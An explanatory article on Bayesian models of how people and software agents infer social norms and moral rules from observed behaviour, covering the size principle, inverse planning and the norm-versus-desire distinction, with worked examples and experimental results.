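# Bayesian models of learning norms and moral theories from few observations

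## How behaviour can be evidence for a rule or a value

Bayesian models of norm learning describe mathematically how a person or a computer program can work out a group's rules and values by watching what its members do. For example, a newcomer to a town might watch people pass a public lawn that has no sign. A paved path runs round the grass, but walking straight across is shorter. The first two people keep to the path, and the third cuts across. The newcomer has to judge from these three observations whether the town forbids walking on the lawn.

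The newcomer cannot tell from three walkers whether there is a rule. The first two may simply have liked the longer walk, and the third may have broken a rule that everybody knows. Still, the newcomer has learned something, and the models calculate how much. People seem to be good at this kind of learning. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) notes that children as young as three can pick up social rules and generalise them. Psychologists use the models to describe human learning, and computer scientists use them to build software agents that can join a group without a list of its rules. Such an agent cannot always rely on being told the rules. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) gives some of the reasons: some norms are implicit, norms change, members and newcomers may lack a common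 vocabulary, and some members may be malicious.

### Norms, obligations and prohibitions

A norm is a rule shared by a group that either requires some kind of action (an obligation) or forbids it (a prohibition). In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) define a norm as a function that takes the history of what an agent has done and returns 0 if the agent has complied and 1 if it has violated the norm. Their prohibitions rule out certain effects at all times, such as emptying an apple orchard. Their obligations have a trigger and a deadline, such as paying the cleaner within 30 time steps. Negation turns either kind into the other, so the division is mostly a matter of convenience.

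Tan and Ong study injunctive norms, which carry a "should", and set aside "descriptive" norms, which are statistical regularities that an observer can learn by counting. In *Norm Identification in Multi-agent Societies*, Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2010) say the "should" involves members of a group expecting the behaviour of one another, possibly punishing someone who fails to comply, and having some way to pass the expectation on. Of these, only punishment is easy for a stranger to see, and it seldom happens in a group that mostly complies, so the newcomer at the lawn has to infer the norm from where people walk.

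### Bayes' rule

A Bayesian learner starts with a hypothesis space, the set of rules or value weightings it can consider. It cannot learn a rule outside this set, however many people it watches. In the lawn example, the space can be as small as two hypotheses: the town forbids walking on the grass, or it has no such rule.

Each hypothesis has a prior, its probability before the observations. The likelihood is the probability of the observed behaviour if that hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the observations. With H for the hypothesis and D for the data:

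P(H | D) = P(H) × P(D | H) / P(D)

The term P(D) is the probability of the data averaged over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one. When another person walks by, the learner uses the old posterior as the new prior and repeats the calculation.

The same rule has an odds form, which compares two hypotheses directly:

P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = P(H₁) / P(H₂) × P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)

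The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which multiplies the odds. It is how many times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. Cranefield and colleagues prefer this form because P(D) cancels out. Computing P(D) requires a complete list of mutually exclusive hypotheses, and candidate norms may not be mutually exclusive. For example, if only two roads lead to a town, a ban on one has the same effect as a duty to take the other. Watching travellers can't distinguish these two norms, because the likelihood ratio between them is always 1. Cranefield and colleagues therefore compare each candidate norm with the hypothesis that there are no norms at all.

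### From choices to likelihoods

A learner who sees someone keep to the path must estimate how probable that behaviour is if the town has a rule requiring it and if it has none. Bayes' rule does not supply these probabilities, so the learner needs a model of how people choose.

Most of this literature uses softmax choice, the assumption that people usually, but not always, take the option of higher value. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, write it in the standard way. If V(a) is the expected value of option a, then

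P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / Σ exp(β × V(a′))

where the sum runs over all the options open to the person. The number β sets how reliably people pick the best one. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows without limit they always take the best option. With only two options the formula depends on nothing but β and the gap in value between them.

A learner with a model of choice can run it backwards, from actions to their causes. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, gave this procedure its name and compared it with vision, where the brain must work back from an image to the scene that produced it. Their observer assumes that an agent plans a reasonably efficient route to its goal, computes how probable the actual route would be for each possible goal, and applies Bayes' rule:

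P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

They tested the idea on 16 people, who watched a dot move across a grid towards one of three marked goals and rated how likely each goal was. A wall stood in the way, and in some displays it had a gap. When the dot went round a wall that had a gap, people gave a lower rating to the goal that had a shorter route through the gap, since a dot heading for that goal would have taken that route. In the same way, the newcomer at the lawn can learn from the walk along the path because the walker did not take a shorter way.

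The best model, which allowed the dot to change its goal on the way, correlated with the ratings at 0.97. A heuristic that used only the dot's latest move reached 0.96, so the model's high correlation is weak evidence for inverse planning. Better evidence comes from the displays where the last move fitted two goals equally well but the earlier path favoured one. There viewers used the whole path, as inverse planning predicts, and the heuristic failed. In a third experiment, 23 people predicted a dot's next route from its earlier ones. A model in which the dot could have a stop to make on the way correlated with their predictions at 0.96, compared with 0.54 for an extended version of the heuristic.

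An observer who can invent as many stops as needed can explain any path perfectly, and inventing enough rules can likewise explain any detour. Bayesian inference limits this by giving complicated explanations a lower prior probability, so they end up more probable than simpler ones only if they fit the behaviour much better.

Baker and colleagues present the method as a way to infer both beliefs and desires, but their experiments test only goals, and they assume that the dot knows the layout of the maze. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan explicitly make the corresponding assumption for norms, that the people being observed know the rules, so that the learner does not have to infer other people's beliefs. The drawback is that a tourist who crosses the lawn without knowing the rule counts as evidence against it.

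### Three walkers, worked by hand

Suppose that crossing the lawn takes a walker 1 unit of effort and going round takes 2. If the town has a rule against crossing, breaking it adds a penalty of 3 units, in guilt or angry looks. Without the rule, crossing is better by 1 unit, and softmax choice with β = 1 gives a probability of 0.73 for crossing and 0.27 for going round. With the rule, going round is better by 2 units, and the probabilities are 0.12 for crossing and 0.88 for going round. Suppose also that the newcomer initially thinks one town in five has such a rule, so the prior odds of a rule are 1 to 4, or 0.25.

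| Walker | Probability if there is a rule | Probability if there is none | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a rule afterwards | Probability of a rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, goes round | 0.88 | 0.27 | 3.3 | 0.82 | 45% |
| Second, goes round | 0.88 | 0.27 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 73% |
| Third, crosses | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 30% |

Seeing two people keep to the path raises the newcomer's probability that there is a rule against walking on the grass from 20% to 73%. Seeing a third person cross the grass reverses most of that increase. If the third person had also kept to the path, the probability would have reached 90%.

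These results depend heavily on the model of how people choose. If β is 3 instead of 1, the newcomer assumes that people choose far more consistently, and the probability of a rule rises to 99% after two walkers, then falls to 22% after the third. The effort of the detour matters too. If going round took 2 units more effort than crossing, instead of 1, the likelihood ratio for a walker on the path would rise from 3.3 to 6.1, because people seldom go that far out of their way without a reason. If it took no extra effort, the ratio would be only 1.9. Baker and colleagues found the same pattern in their third experiment, where longer deviations from the direct route gave viewers stronger grounds for inferring a stop. Multiplying the ratios also treats each walker as a separate piece of evidence. If the second walker was merely following the first, the newcomer has counted one observation twice.

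Nobody at a lawn does this arithmetic, and much evidence shows that people handle numerical probabilities badly. This is an objection to Bayesian accounts of human thought, but it does not apply to software agents. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, reply that the objection concerns precise calibration within an already specified model, whereas much of the research is about which causes people consider and how they use them. In that research, people do show some of the expected patterns, such as explaining away, in which those who learn of one plausible cause put less weight on the others. A newcomer who notices that the grass is soaking wet has less need for a rule to explain why people stay off it. The reply is fair, but it supports the direction of people's inferences better than it supports the percentages.

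### Learning the pattern behind the cases

The prior of one in five was arbitrary. A hierarchical Bayesian model lets the learner estimate it from experience, by learning about individual cases and the general pattern behind them at the same time. In this example, the lower level of the model represents whether each lawn has the rule, and the upper level represents how common such rules are in the area. Evidence about one lawn changes the learner's estimate of how common the rules are, and that estimate becomes the prior for the next lawn.

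Suppose the guess of one in five carries as much weight as five lawns already seen, one of them with a ban. The newcomer then learns for certain that four more lawns have bans. The tally is now five out of nine, so the probability of a ban on the next lawn starts at 56% instead of 20%. Seeing one walker keep to the path there raises it to 80%, compared with 45% before the newcomer learned about the other four lawns. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, use the term overhypothesis for this sort of learned expectation about what rules are usually like.

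Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues apply the same structure to values. In their model, each person's values vary around their group's average, and the learner estimates that average and each person's values together. After watching some members of a group, the learner can make a reasonable guess about the values of a member it has never seen. But if it sorts people into the wrong groups, it will apply what it learned about some people to others who don't share their values.

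### Rules and weights

A walker either complies with the lawn rule or violates it. Other models learn welfare weights, which measure how much one person's welfare counts in another person's decisions. These weights vary by degree, and people can't violate them as they can a rule.

*Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence* (Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) uses a choice to show how behaviour can reveal how much a person values someone else's welfare. The person can give up 1 unit of welfare so that somebody else gains 3. If the person gives the other's welfare a weight of w and always takes the better option, they will give up the unit whenever 3w is greater than 1. If they refuse, w is below a third. If they later give up 1 unit so that the other gains 10, w must be above a tenth. Under softmax choice, these limits become probabilistic, but the reasoning stays the same, and each new ratio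 of loss to gain narrows the range.

A rule about lawns predicts only how people will behave on lawns, while the weight a person gives to someone else's gains helps predict any decision that affects that other person, including kinds of decision the learner has never seen. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues attach these weights to six general principles, such as kinship and group membership. They call a weighted set of such principles a moral theory, though they grant that it covers only one part of what people ordinarily mean by morality. In both kinds of model, the learner infers the rule or weight from people's choices, treating a rule as a penalty for breaking it and a weight as a share in someone else's gain.

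### Where the models came from

Between 2008 and 2017, three fields converged on inferring rules and values from behaviour. In research on concepts, Goodman and colleagues had by 2008 modelled category learning as Bayesian inference about the rule that defines the category. Research on theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others, contributed inverse planning, which Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) had sketched in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*. *Help or Hinder*, by Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), extended it to scenes with several agents, where an observer infers whether one agent means to help or hinder another, which is close to inferring a welfare weight. In research on multi-agent systems, meaning groups of interacting programs, Savarimuthu and colleagues (2010) designed agents that used data mining to find which events, such as littering in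 a park, tended to come just before one agent shouted at another. Cranefield and colleagues applied Bayes' rule to the same task in 2016. That year, *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, by Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, applied the size principle from word learning to moral rules. Under this principle, the narrower of two rules that fit the examples gains probability with each new example. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues drew on both inverse planning and the work of Nichols's group in their 2017 model of moral learning.

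## Learning the scope of a rule from one or a few examples

A newcomer who has decided that the town has a rule about its lawn still doesn't know what the rule covers. It may forbid only walking on the grass, or it may also require people to stop their dogs from running across it. It may apply to everyone or only to residents. Children face this problem with almost every rule they learn. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) points out that parents seldom teach young children moral rules explicitly, and when they do, they mostly say things like "no!" or "don't!".

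Many of the rules people learn as children forbid causing an outcome but not allowing it. Lopez (2018), in *Learning Moral Rules*, gives the example of an adult who may scold a child more harshly for taking another child's cookie than for failing to share one, though either can upset the other child. Ayars and Nichols call a rule act-based if it prohibits producing an outcome, and consequence-based if it also prohibits allowing the outcome. Taking the cookie breaks both kinds of rule. People tend to infer the act-based rule, even though a child who has only heard adults object to such acts seems to have no grounds for preferring it.

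### The size principle

Suppose a playgroup has a rule about spilling paint. An act-based rule forbids a child to spill paint, and can be broken in 4 ways. A consequence-based rule also forbids a child to stand by while paint spills, and can be broken in 8 ways. A teacher points out three violations, and in each one a child has spilled the paint. In 2016 Nichols and colleagues proposed that such examples favour the act-based rule because it is the narrower of the two.

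Suppose also that the teacher picks violations at random from all the ways to break the rule. The probability of picking any particular spill is then 1/4 under the act-based rule and 1/8 under the consequence-based one. For three spills, the probabilities are (1/4)³ = 1/64 and (1/8)³ = 1/512, so the likelihood ratio is 2³ = 8. A learner who starts with even odds gives the act-based rule a probability of 67% after one example, 80% after two, and 89% after three.

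For a hypothesis h that fits all n examples, the likelihood is

P(D | h) = (1 / size(h))ⁿ

and if even one example falls outside h, the likelihood is zero. When two rules both fit, the narrower one gains a factor of (larger size / smaller size)ⁿ. The wider rule loses ground because it spreads its probability over cases that never turn up. Nichols and colleagues illustrate this with dice. Someone rolls 1, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 4, 1 with a die that has either four sides or ten. Both dice could produce these numbers, but the four-sided die is (10/4)⁸, or about 1,500, times more likely to produce them.

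Lopez, who worked on the 2016 experiments, describes a word-learning study in which three- and four-year-olds heard a new word for a Dalmatian. After one example, they took the word to mean dogs in general. After three examples, all Dalmatians, they took it to mean only Dalmatians. The children's expectation that words name broad kinds outweighed the size principle when they had one example, but not when they had three.

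Violations are harder to count than dice or dogs. Nobody knows how many ways there are to allow a bad outcome, so the modeler has to choose how many violations each rule covers. If there were 20 ways of standing by for every way of spilling, a single spill would favour the act-based rule by 21 to 1.

### Why the source of the examples matters

The formula holds only if the examples are drawn at random from the cases the rule covers. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2020), in *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, explicitly assume that the learner takes each violation to be an independent random sample from the true rule. Without this assumption, the narrow rule can lose its advantage.

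Suppose the teacher comments on every incident that happens, rather than picking out violations. If the playroom has 20 equally likely kinds of incident, the probability of any three particular spills is (1/20)³ under either rule, and the teacher is certain to object to them under both. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the child learns nothing from the three spills about which rule is in force. The child can learn the difference only by seeing whether the teacher objects when someone stands by while paint spills.

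The advantage also disappears if the teacher notices only spills. The examples then come from the same 4 cases under both rules, and the ratio is again 1. If the teacher notices bystanders half as often as spills, the ratio for each example is 1.5 instead of 2, and three examples together give a ratio of 3.4 instead of 8. Real parents can also see a child do something more easily than they can see a child fail to do something. If children know this, they should infer less from being scolded mostly for acts.

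### Acts and omissions in the laboratory

Nichols and colleagues tested the idea by teaching people unfamiliar rules. Participants saw examples of violations and then judged new cases, according to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the paper. When every example showed someone whose action caused an outcome, participants applied the rule to other people who caused similar outcomes. They extended it to people who failed to prevent such an outcome only if the examples had included failures of that kind.

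The size principle predicts this from several examples, but Ayars and Nichols report that in the 2016 experiments, one intentional violation was enough for people to infer an act-based rule. In the playgroup example, one violation raises the learner's confidence in the act-based rule only from 50% to 67%. Either people think the consequence-based rule covers far more than twice as many cases as the act-based rule, or they already expected the rule to be act-based.

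A nativist, someone who thinks that people are born with part of their morality, could say that this expectation is innate. Ayars and Nichols suggest instead that it is an overhypothesis: most of the rules people learn are act-based, so people come to expect that the next one will be too. They tested this in three studies:

- In the first, participants learned either three act-based rules or three consequence-based rules, and then met a new rule. Those who had learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think that the new rule also prohibited allowing the outcome.
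- In the second, participants learned either one consequence-based rule or three. Those who had learned three were more likely to think that the new rule was consequence-based.
- In the third, participants read examples of laws that punish people either for what they do or for accidents, as strict liability laws do. Those who had read about the accident laws were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

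The results show that experience can change what people expect of a new rule, but the original expectation may not have come from experience, since an innate expectation that people can revise would shift in the same way. Ayars and Nichols claim only that the bias might be learned.

It is also a little surprising that three rules had any effect. If someone had encountered only ten rules, nine of them act-based, then three consequence-based rules would lower their expectation that the next one is act-based from 90% to 69%. But if they had encountered a thousand rules, 900 of them act-based, the same three would hardly change it. Adults have encountered a great many rules, so the participants were probably learning what rules were like in this particular experiment rather than revising a lifelong expectation.

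The theory also depends on whether most rules are act-based. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, mentions recorded conversations which suggest that adults mostly tell children what the children themselves should or shouldn't do. But May also notes how often people wrong each other by omission, such as by leaving debts unpaid, not answering emails or forgetting birthdays. A child who often hears complaints about omissions has less reason to expect a new rule to cover only acts.

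### Whether a rule binds one group or everyone

Rules also differ in whom they bind. Partington and colleagues call a norm parochial if it applies to only some groups and inclusive if it applies to everyone. Many psychologists think people are biased towards parochial norms. In experiments by Roberts and colleagues, for example, children heard that imaginary creatures called Hibbles eat red berries and that others called Glerks eat purple ones. Most of the children then said it was not okay for a Glerk to eat red berries.

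The size principle offers another explanation. If every known violator belongs to one group, a rule for that group alone is the narrower hypothesis, and it should gain more support when the group is smaller. An automatic bias towards group rules would not depend on the group's size, so varying the size can distinguish the two explanations.

Partington and colleagues showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants. In most conditions, the inhabitants were split into Hibbles and Glerks, and about 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video labelled four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, as breaking the rule. That group made up 20%, 50%, 80% or all of the population. Participants then judged whether other ribbon-wearers were breaking the rule, and repeated the task with hats. In a second study, 120 children aged five to eight did the same task online, with the 20% and 80% groups only.

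The table gives the share of judgments that extended the rule beyond the group in the video, next to the predictions of a Bayesian model with even prior odds.

| Size of the group in the video | Model | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the island | under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |
| 100% | 50% | 70% | not tested |

The adults' answers shifted in the direction that the size principle predicts, but among the children, only the older ones' answers clearly did. Seven- and eight-year-olds limited the rule to the one group on 33% of trials when that group was a fifth of the island, and on 18% when it was four-fifths. Five- and six-year-olds did so on 8% and 15% of trials, a slight difference in the opposite direction. These figures exclude the 22% of children's trials in which the child didn't apply the rule even to the group in the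 video. When the children put the rule in their own words, they described a parochial rule 45% of the time for the small group and 31% for the large one. Partington and colleagues found some of this sensitivity to group size in the younger children too.

Both adults and children inferred much more inclusive rules than the model did. Partington and colleagues conclude that people start with a prior favouring inclusive rules, perhaps an overhypothesis that norms apply broadly unless one learns otherwise. Without such a prior, a learner who follows the size principle could never conclude from one group's violations that a rule applies to everyone.

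But no single prior fits the adults' answers. To get the model to 28% for the smallest group, the prior odds of an inclusive rule would have to be about 240 to 1, compared with about 10 to 1 for the 50% group and a little over 2 to 1 for the 80% group. The adults responded to group size far more weakly than the formula predicts, as though they gave four violations less weight than the formula gives one. Perhaps they didn't regard the four islanders in the video as random samples from the rule. Their priors may also have differed widely, which would flatten the average.

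Fu (2023), in *Do we have a unified moral faculty?*, agrees with Nichols that people are not born with a moral faculty, but argues that they don't learn morality by Bayesian inference either. Fu objects that the size principle has no robust effect in moral thinking, and the island results partly support this, since they show only a small effect. If the size principle explains how young children learn the scope of rules, it is also odd that five-year-olds don't apply it more clearly here. Three-year-olds can already pick up rules, and Partington and colleagues note that children of three and a half use similar statistics to work out what another person likes. Fu also objects that Bayesian learning requires people to be free of irrelevant bias and willing to update on new evidence. This is less convincing, because a Bayesian learner can start from a lopsided prior and still update correctly.

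The case against an automatic group bias is stronger. In *Is children's norm learning rational?*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2021) review experiments with 1,369 children and argue that researchers were wrong to compare children's answers with chance, because even an unbiased learner should favour a parochial rule if all the evidence concerns one group. However, the island experiments are about strangers wearing ribbons, and Partington and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn differently when their own group is involved or when the rule is a moral one.

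### Nichols's general theory

In *Rational Rules* (2021), Nichols combines these findings into a theory of how people acquire a whole system of norms. His main claim is that they do this with the same general-purpose learning procedures they use for words and other subjects. The size principle explains how people learn that a rule is act-based, and overhypotheses explain why they expect the next rule to be act-based too.

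The theory also covers actions that no rule mentions. People often assume that whatever isn't forbidden is allowed, which philosophers call the principle of natural liberty. The opposite assumption, that whatever isn't allowed is forbidden, is the residual prohibition principle. Nichols argues that people can learn either one by assuming that their teachers are well informed and choose helpful examples. A teacher who lists only prohibitions is probably listing the exceptions, so everything else is allowed. If a teacher lists only permissions, everything else is probably forbidden.

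*Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues, 2023) reports a replication of Nichols and Gaus's 2018 experiment on how people infer the scope of rules. The researchers told 80 adults about a farm where the mice have just two rules. Half of the adults read that mice may visit the red barn and the yellow barn, and the other half that mice must not visit them. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 6, how permissible it was for a mouse to visit the green barn. The average was 1.9 after the permissions and 5.7 after the prohibitions.

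The results for obligations were less clear. When 40 other adults read that mice must visit the red and yellow barns, they tended to think that visiting the green barn was not forbidden. Children aged four to six drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of rule. If helpful teaching explains the adults' answers, it's unclear why the children gave the opposite ones.

Nichols uses a different kind of evidence, whether people agree, to explain why they treat some moral claims as universal and others as relative to a culture. Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, found that people take agreement as a sign that a claim is true everywhere. May reports that Nichols compares this to a child in Australia who believes that July is a winter month and then hears people in films call it a summer month. The child can explain the disagreement by concluding that the answer depends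 on where one lives.

The learner's evidence is mostly what other people say or treat as a violation, and those people may be wrong. *Learning social rules* objects that learning a rule is different from understanding its purpose. Someone who knows what a rule is for can ask whether it should also cover omissions, or whether a right to vote should belong only to men. May raises a similar problem with moral change. Americans' attitudes to gay people improved quickly across many age groups and religious denominations, but May doubts that people were learning from new examples of violations. May thinks a larger factor was that people already loved friends and relatives who later came out as gay, and had to reconcile this love with their disapproval. A theory can correctly explain how people learn the rules around them without explaining this kind of reasoning.

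### The rival accounts

Nichols's theory competes with two other explanations of why people draw fine moral distinctions, and both start from the trolley problem. Most people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but not to push someone in front of it to save the five. These judgments fit the doctrine of double effect, the principle that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect.

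John Mikhail, a legal scholar who co-wrote the barn study, argues that children could not learn such a distinction from what they see and hear. To apply it, they must track ends, means, side effects and wrongs such as battery, and hardly anyone explains these to them. Mikhail concludes that people are born with a moral grammar, much as the linguist Noam Chomsky holds that they are born with a grammar for language. Carchidi (2020) defends this view and describes the rules and principles as innate and allowing only limited diversity in their expression.

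Nichols replies with the size principle. The harms people cause intentionally are a subset of the harms they cause knowingly. In May's example, a child might make a classmate cry to create a diversion, or might set off the fire alarm knowing that the classmate will cry. If adults object only to cases of the first kind, the narrower rule, which forbids only intentional harm, becomes more probable, and the child learns something like the doctrine of double effect rather than being born with it.

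This shows that a child could learn the distinction from the right examples, but not that children hear enough of them. Mikhail argues that such learning is unlikely, not impossible. To settle the matter, researchers would have to count both the cases that adults correct and the harmful side effects that they let pass. May also suggests a test with AI systems. If they could not learn moral rules under the conditions in which children learn them, that would count against Nichols.

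The other rival explanation is that people condemn pushing a man to his death more than pulling a switch because pushing him is more upsetting. Nichols and Mallon (2006), in *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, tested this in two experiments with versions of the dilemmas that had as little emotional force as possible. People still made the same distinction. This is good evidence that the distinction doesn't require strong emotion, though the result is as consistent with an innate grammar as with a learned rule. According to May, Nichols still regards emotion as essential to normal moral thinking.

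### Where the candidate rules come from

A learner can use the size principle only to choose between rules they have already thought of. To compare "don't spill paint" with "don't let paint spill", a child must have some idea of agents, causes, intentions and wrongness. A nativist can accept everything Nichols says about statistics and still argue that these ideas are the innate part of morality.

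Nichols concedes that the theory assumes these concepts and the candidate rules. The claim in *Rational Rules* is about how people learn from the evidence, and the procedures it describes are not specific to morality. Lopez replies similarly to a reader of *Learning Moral Rules* that children probably have innate social and normative capacities, but that these are not restricted to morality, so there may be no need for an innate moral theory as well. This reply is convincing for the concepts of cause and intention, which children need to understand any kind of behaviour. It is less convincing for the concept of wrongness. If that concept is innate, the remaining disagreement with nativists is about how much of morality is innate.

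The choice of candidate rules also affects the calculation. The playgroup example had two possible rules, but three incidents with paint fit a huge number of others, such as a rule against spilling red paint before lunch. The narrowest would forbid only those three incidents. Partington and colleagues, citing Xu and Tenenbaum, who carried out the Dalmatian study, note that if every logically possible hypothesis had the same prior, the size principle would favour this narrowest rule and the learner would never generalise. So the learner must begin with a limited set of candidates or with a prior that favours the more natural ones. Some software agents generate their candidates from a formal grammar, but where children's candidates come from is still an open question.

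## Telling a shared norm from a private desire

Someone at a shared lunch skips the pickled fish. Perhaps guests are supposed to leave it for the hosts, or perhaps this person just dislikes pickled fish. A newcomer who has seen only the behaviour has to tell these explanations apart before asking how widely any rule applies.

Tan and Ong begin with a similar puzzle in a foreign cafeteria. One customer walks across the room to return a tray, a second leaves a tray on the table, and a third loudly scolds the second. They propose that people solve such puzzles by assuming that desires belong to individuals, while everyone in the same setting shares its norms. A newcomer who assumes this learns little about one stranger's desires from another's, but can combine evidence about a norm across people. The same assumption simplifies learning for Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulated agents.

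### The network

Tan and Ong express this idea as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects. Their network has only two people. An actor either complies with a possible norm or doesn't. If the actor doesn't comply, a judge who saw it can object or stay silent. There are five variables, each with two values:

- N: whether the norm exists
- D₁: whether the actor wants to do the act
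- A₁: whether the actor does it
- D₂: whether the judge wants the outcome of the act
- A₂: whether the judge objects

Each person has their own D, but there is only one N, and it affects both of them. In the fullest version, when the actor has not complied, the probability of any combination of values is

P(N, D₁, D₂, A₁, A₂) = P(N) × P(D₁ | N) × P(D₂ | N) × P(A₁ | D₁, N) × P(A₂ | D₂, N)

The learner can't see desires, so to judge the norm from the actor's behaviour it adds up the possibilities:

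P(N | A₁) ∝ P(N) × Σ P(D₁ | N) × P(A₁ | D₁, N)

where the sum runs over both values of D₁.

Tan and Ong compare three versions of the network. In the "fully connected" version, a norm changes what people want and also affects their actions directly, for instance because they expect disapproval. In the "joint effect" version, norms and desires both affect actions, but norms don't affect desires. Tan and Ong liken this to Kant's distinction between desire and duty. In the "desire mediation" version, which they link to Hume, a norm affects what people do only by changing what they want. All three versions describe how ordinary people think about norms, not what norms are.

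### How one cause explains away the other

Suppose that, without a norm against taking pickled fish, half of people always take it and the other half, who dislike it, never do. If there is a norm, each person leaves the fish with a probability of 95%, whatever their tastes. The newcomer initially gives the norm a probability of 20%, as with the lawn.

When the first guest passes over the bowl, both possible causes become more likely. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, which raises the probability of a norm to 32%. The probability that this guest dislikes the fish rises from 50% to 84%.

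But either cause can explain away the other, just as wet grass could explain away a rule about the lawn. If the guest mentions hating pickled fish, the ratio falls to 0.95/1 and the probability of a norm drops back to 19%, because such a guest would have left the fish anyway. If the newcomer instead learns from the host that there is a norm, the probability that the guest dislikes the fish falls back from 84% to 50%.

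Explaining away also works in the other direction. Knowing that the guest loves pickled fish lets the newcomer rule out dislike, so in this example only a norm could explain why the guest left it. Tan and Ong mention someone who picks up trash from the sidewalk. Few people enjoy this, so an observer is more likely to attribute it to an obligation.

### Five people, or one person five times

If five different guests pass over the fish, each choice is separate evidence, so the likelihood ratio is 1.9⁵, or about 25. The probability of a norm rises from 20% to 86%.

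If one guest passes over it at five lunches, the probability of all five refusals without a norm is 0.5, not 0.5⁵, because a single dislike explains them all. With a norm, the probability is 0.95⁵, or 0.77, so the refusals are only about 1.5 times as likely with a norm as without one.

| Refusals seen | Ratio, different people | Probability of a norm | Ratio, same person | Probability of a norm |
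|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 32% | 1.9 | 32% |
| 2 | 3.6 | 47% | 1.8 | 31% |
| 3 | 6.9 | 63% | 1.7 | 30% |
| 5 | 25 | 86% | 1.5 | 28% |

The same person's later refusals slightly weaken the case for a norm, because a guest who dislikes the fish will refuse it every time, while someone who is only following a rule will occasionally slip. The 95% figure is a simplification, since a rule against pickled fish is unlikely to make people who hate it start eating it. If people who hate it never ate it, and people who like it obeyed the norm 90% of the time, five refusals by one person would give a ratio of 1.6, which is about the same.

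The advantage of watching many people depends on their tastes being independent. If there is instead a 50% chance that the fish has gone off and nobody wants it, five refusals by five people give a ratio of only 1.5, the same as five refusals by one person. The spoiled fish could explain all five refusals without a norm. Guests who copy one another weaken the evidence in a similar way.

A single exception can greatly weaken the case for a norm. If a sixth guest takes some fish, the ratio for that act is 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, and the probability of a norm falls from 86% to 38%. If another guest then objects, the probability should rise again.

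### Trays and litter

Tan and Ong tested their model on 200 American adults, who each read two stories online. In one, Bailey finishes a meal and leaves the tray on the table, and Casey, who has been watching, may ask Bailey to return it. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street, and Darcy may ask Avery to pick it up. The first story involves a possible obligation and the second a possible prohibition.

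Some participants supplied the probabilities the model needs, such as how likely Bailey would be to return the tray if there were a norm but Bailey didn't want to. Others, about 50 for each story, judged how likely the norm and the desires were after seeing what the characters did. Tan and Ong compared these judgments with the results of the full model and of versions that left out either norms or desires. The table gives the correlations.

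| Version of the model | Trays | Litter |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

In both stories, people thought the norm less likely after the actor failed to comply and more likely again after the judge objected. All three full versions of the model reproduce this pattern, which suggests that people combine evidence from individuals in different roles, as the model assumes.

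The correlations help less in choosing between the versions. Tan and Ong favour the fully connected one, but for the trays it did worst of the three and no better than the version without norms. It did best for the litter, where the desire mediation version gave the norm too high a probability after Avery dropped the paper, because it attributed the act mainly to Avery's desire to drop it. The joint effect version made the same mistake to a lesser extent. Averaged over both stories, the correlations for the fully connected and joint effect versions were almost the same, at 0.939 and 0.931.

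The probabilities that participants supplied are the better argument for the fully connected version. Participants thought a norm would change what the characters wanted, contrary to the joint effect version. They also thought it would change what the characters did even if their desires stayed the same, contrary to desire mediation.

The experiment did not test explaining away directly, since nobody judged the norm after learning what the actor wanted. It also did not compare many actors with many acts, because each story had one actor who acted once. Participants already knew these norms. Before anyone in a story acted, many were certain that the norm existed, so compliance could do little to raise their confidence. Tan and Ong suggested that later experiments use a more alien setting.

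### Learning the norms of an unfamiliar group

In *A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms*, Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026) used such a setting, showing participants animations of groups of five cartoon characters, some of whom moved in straight lines. Before watching, participants put the probability of a norm at about 50%, so they had no strong expectation either way.

In the first experiment, the 32 participants were more confident that there was a norm when more characters moved in the same way. In the second, also with 32 participants, some characters deviated from the pattern. Participants thought a norm was less likely than not when only a quarter of the characters shown followed the pattern, were undecided when half did, and thought a norm was likely when three-quarters or more did.

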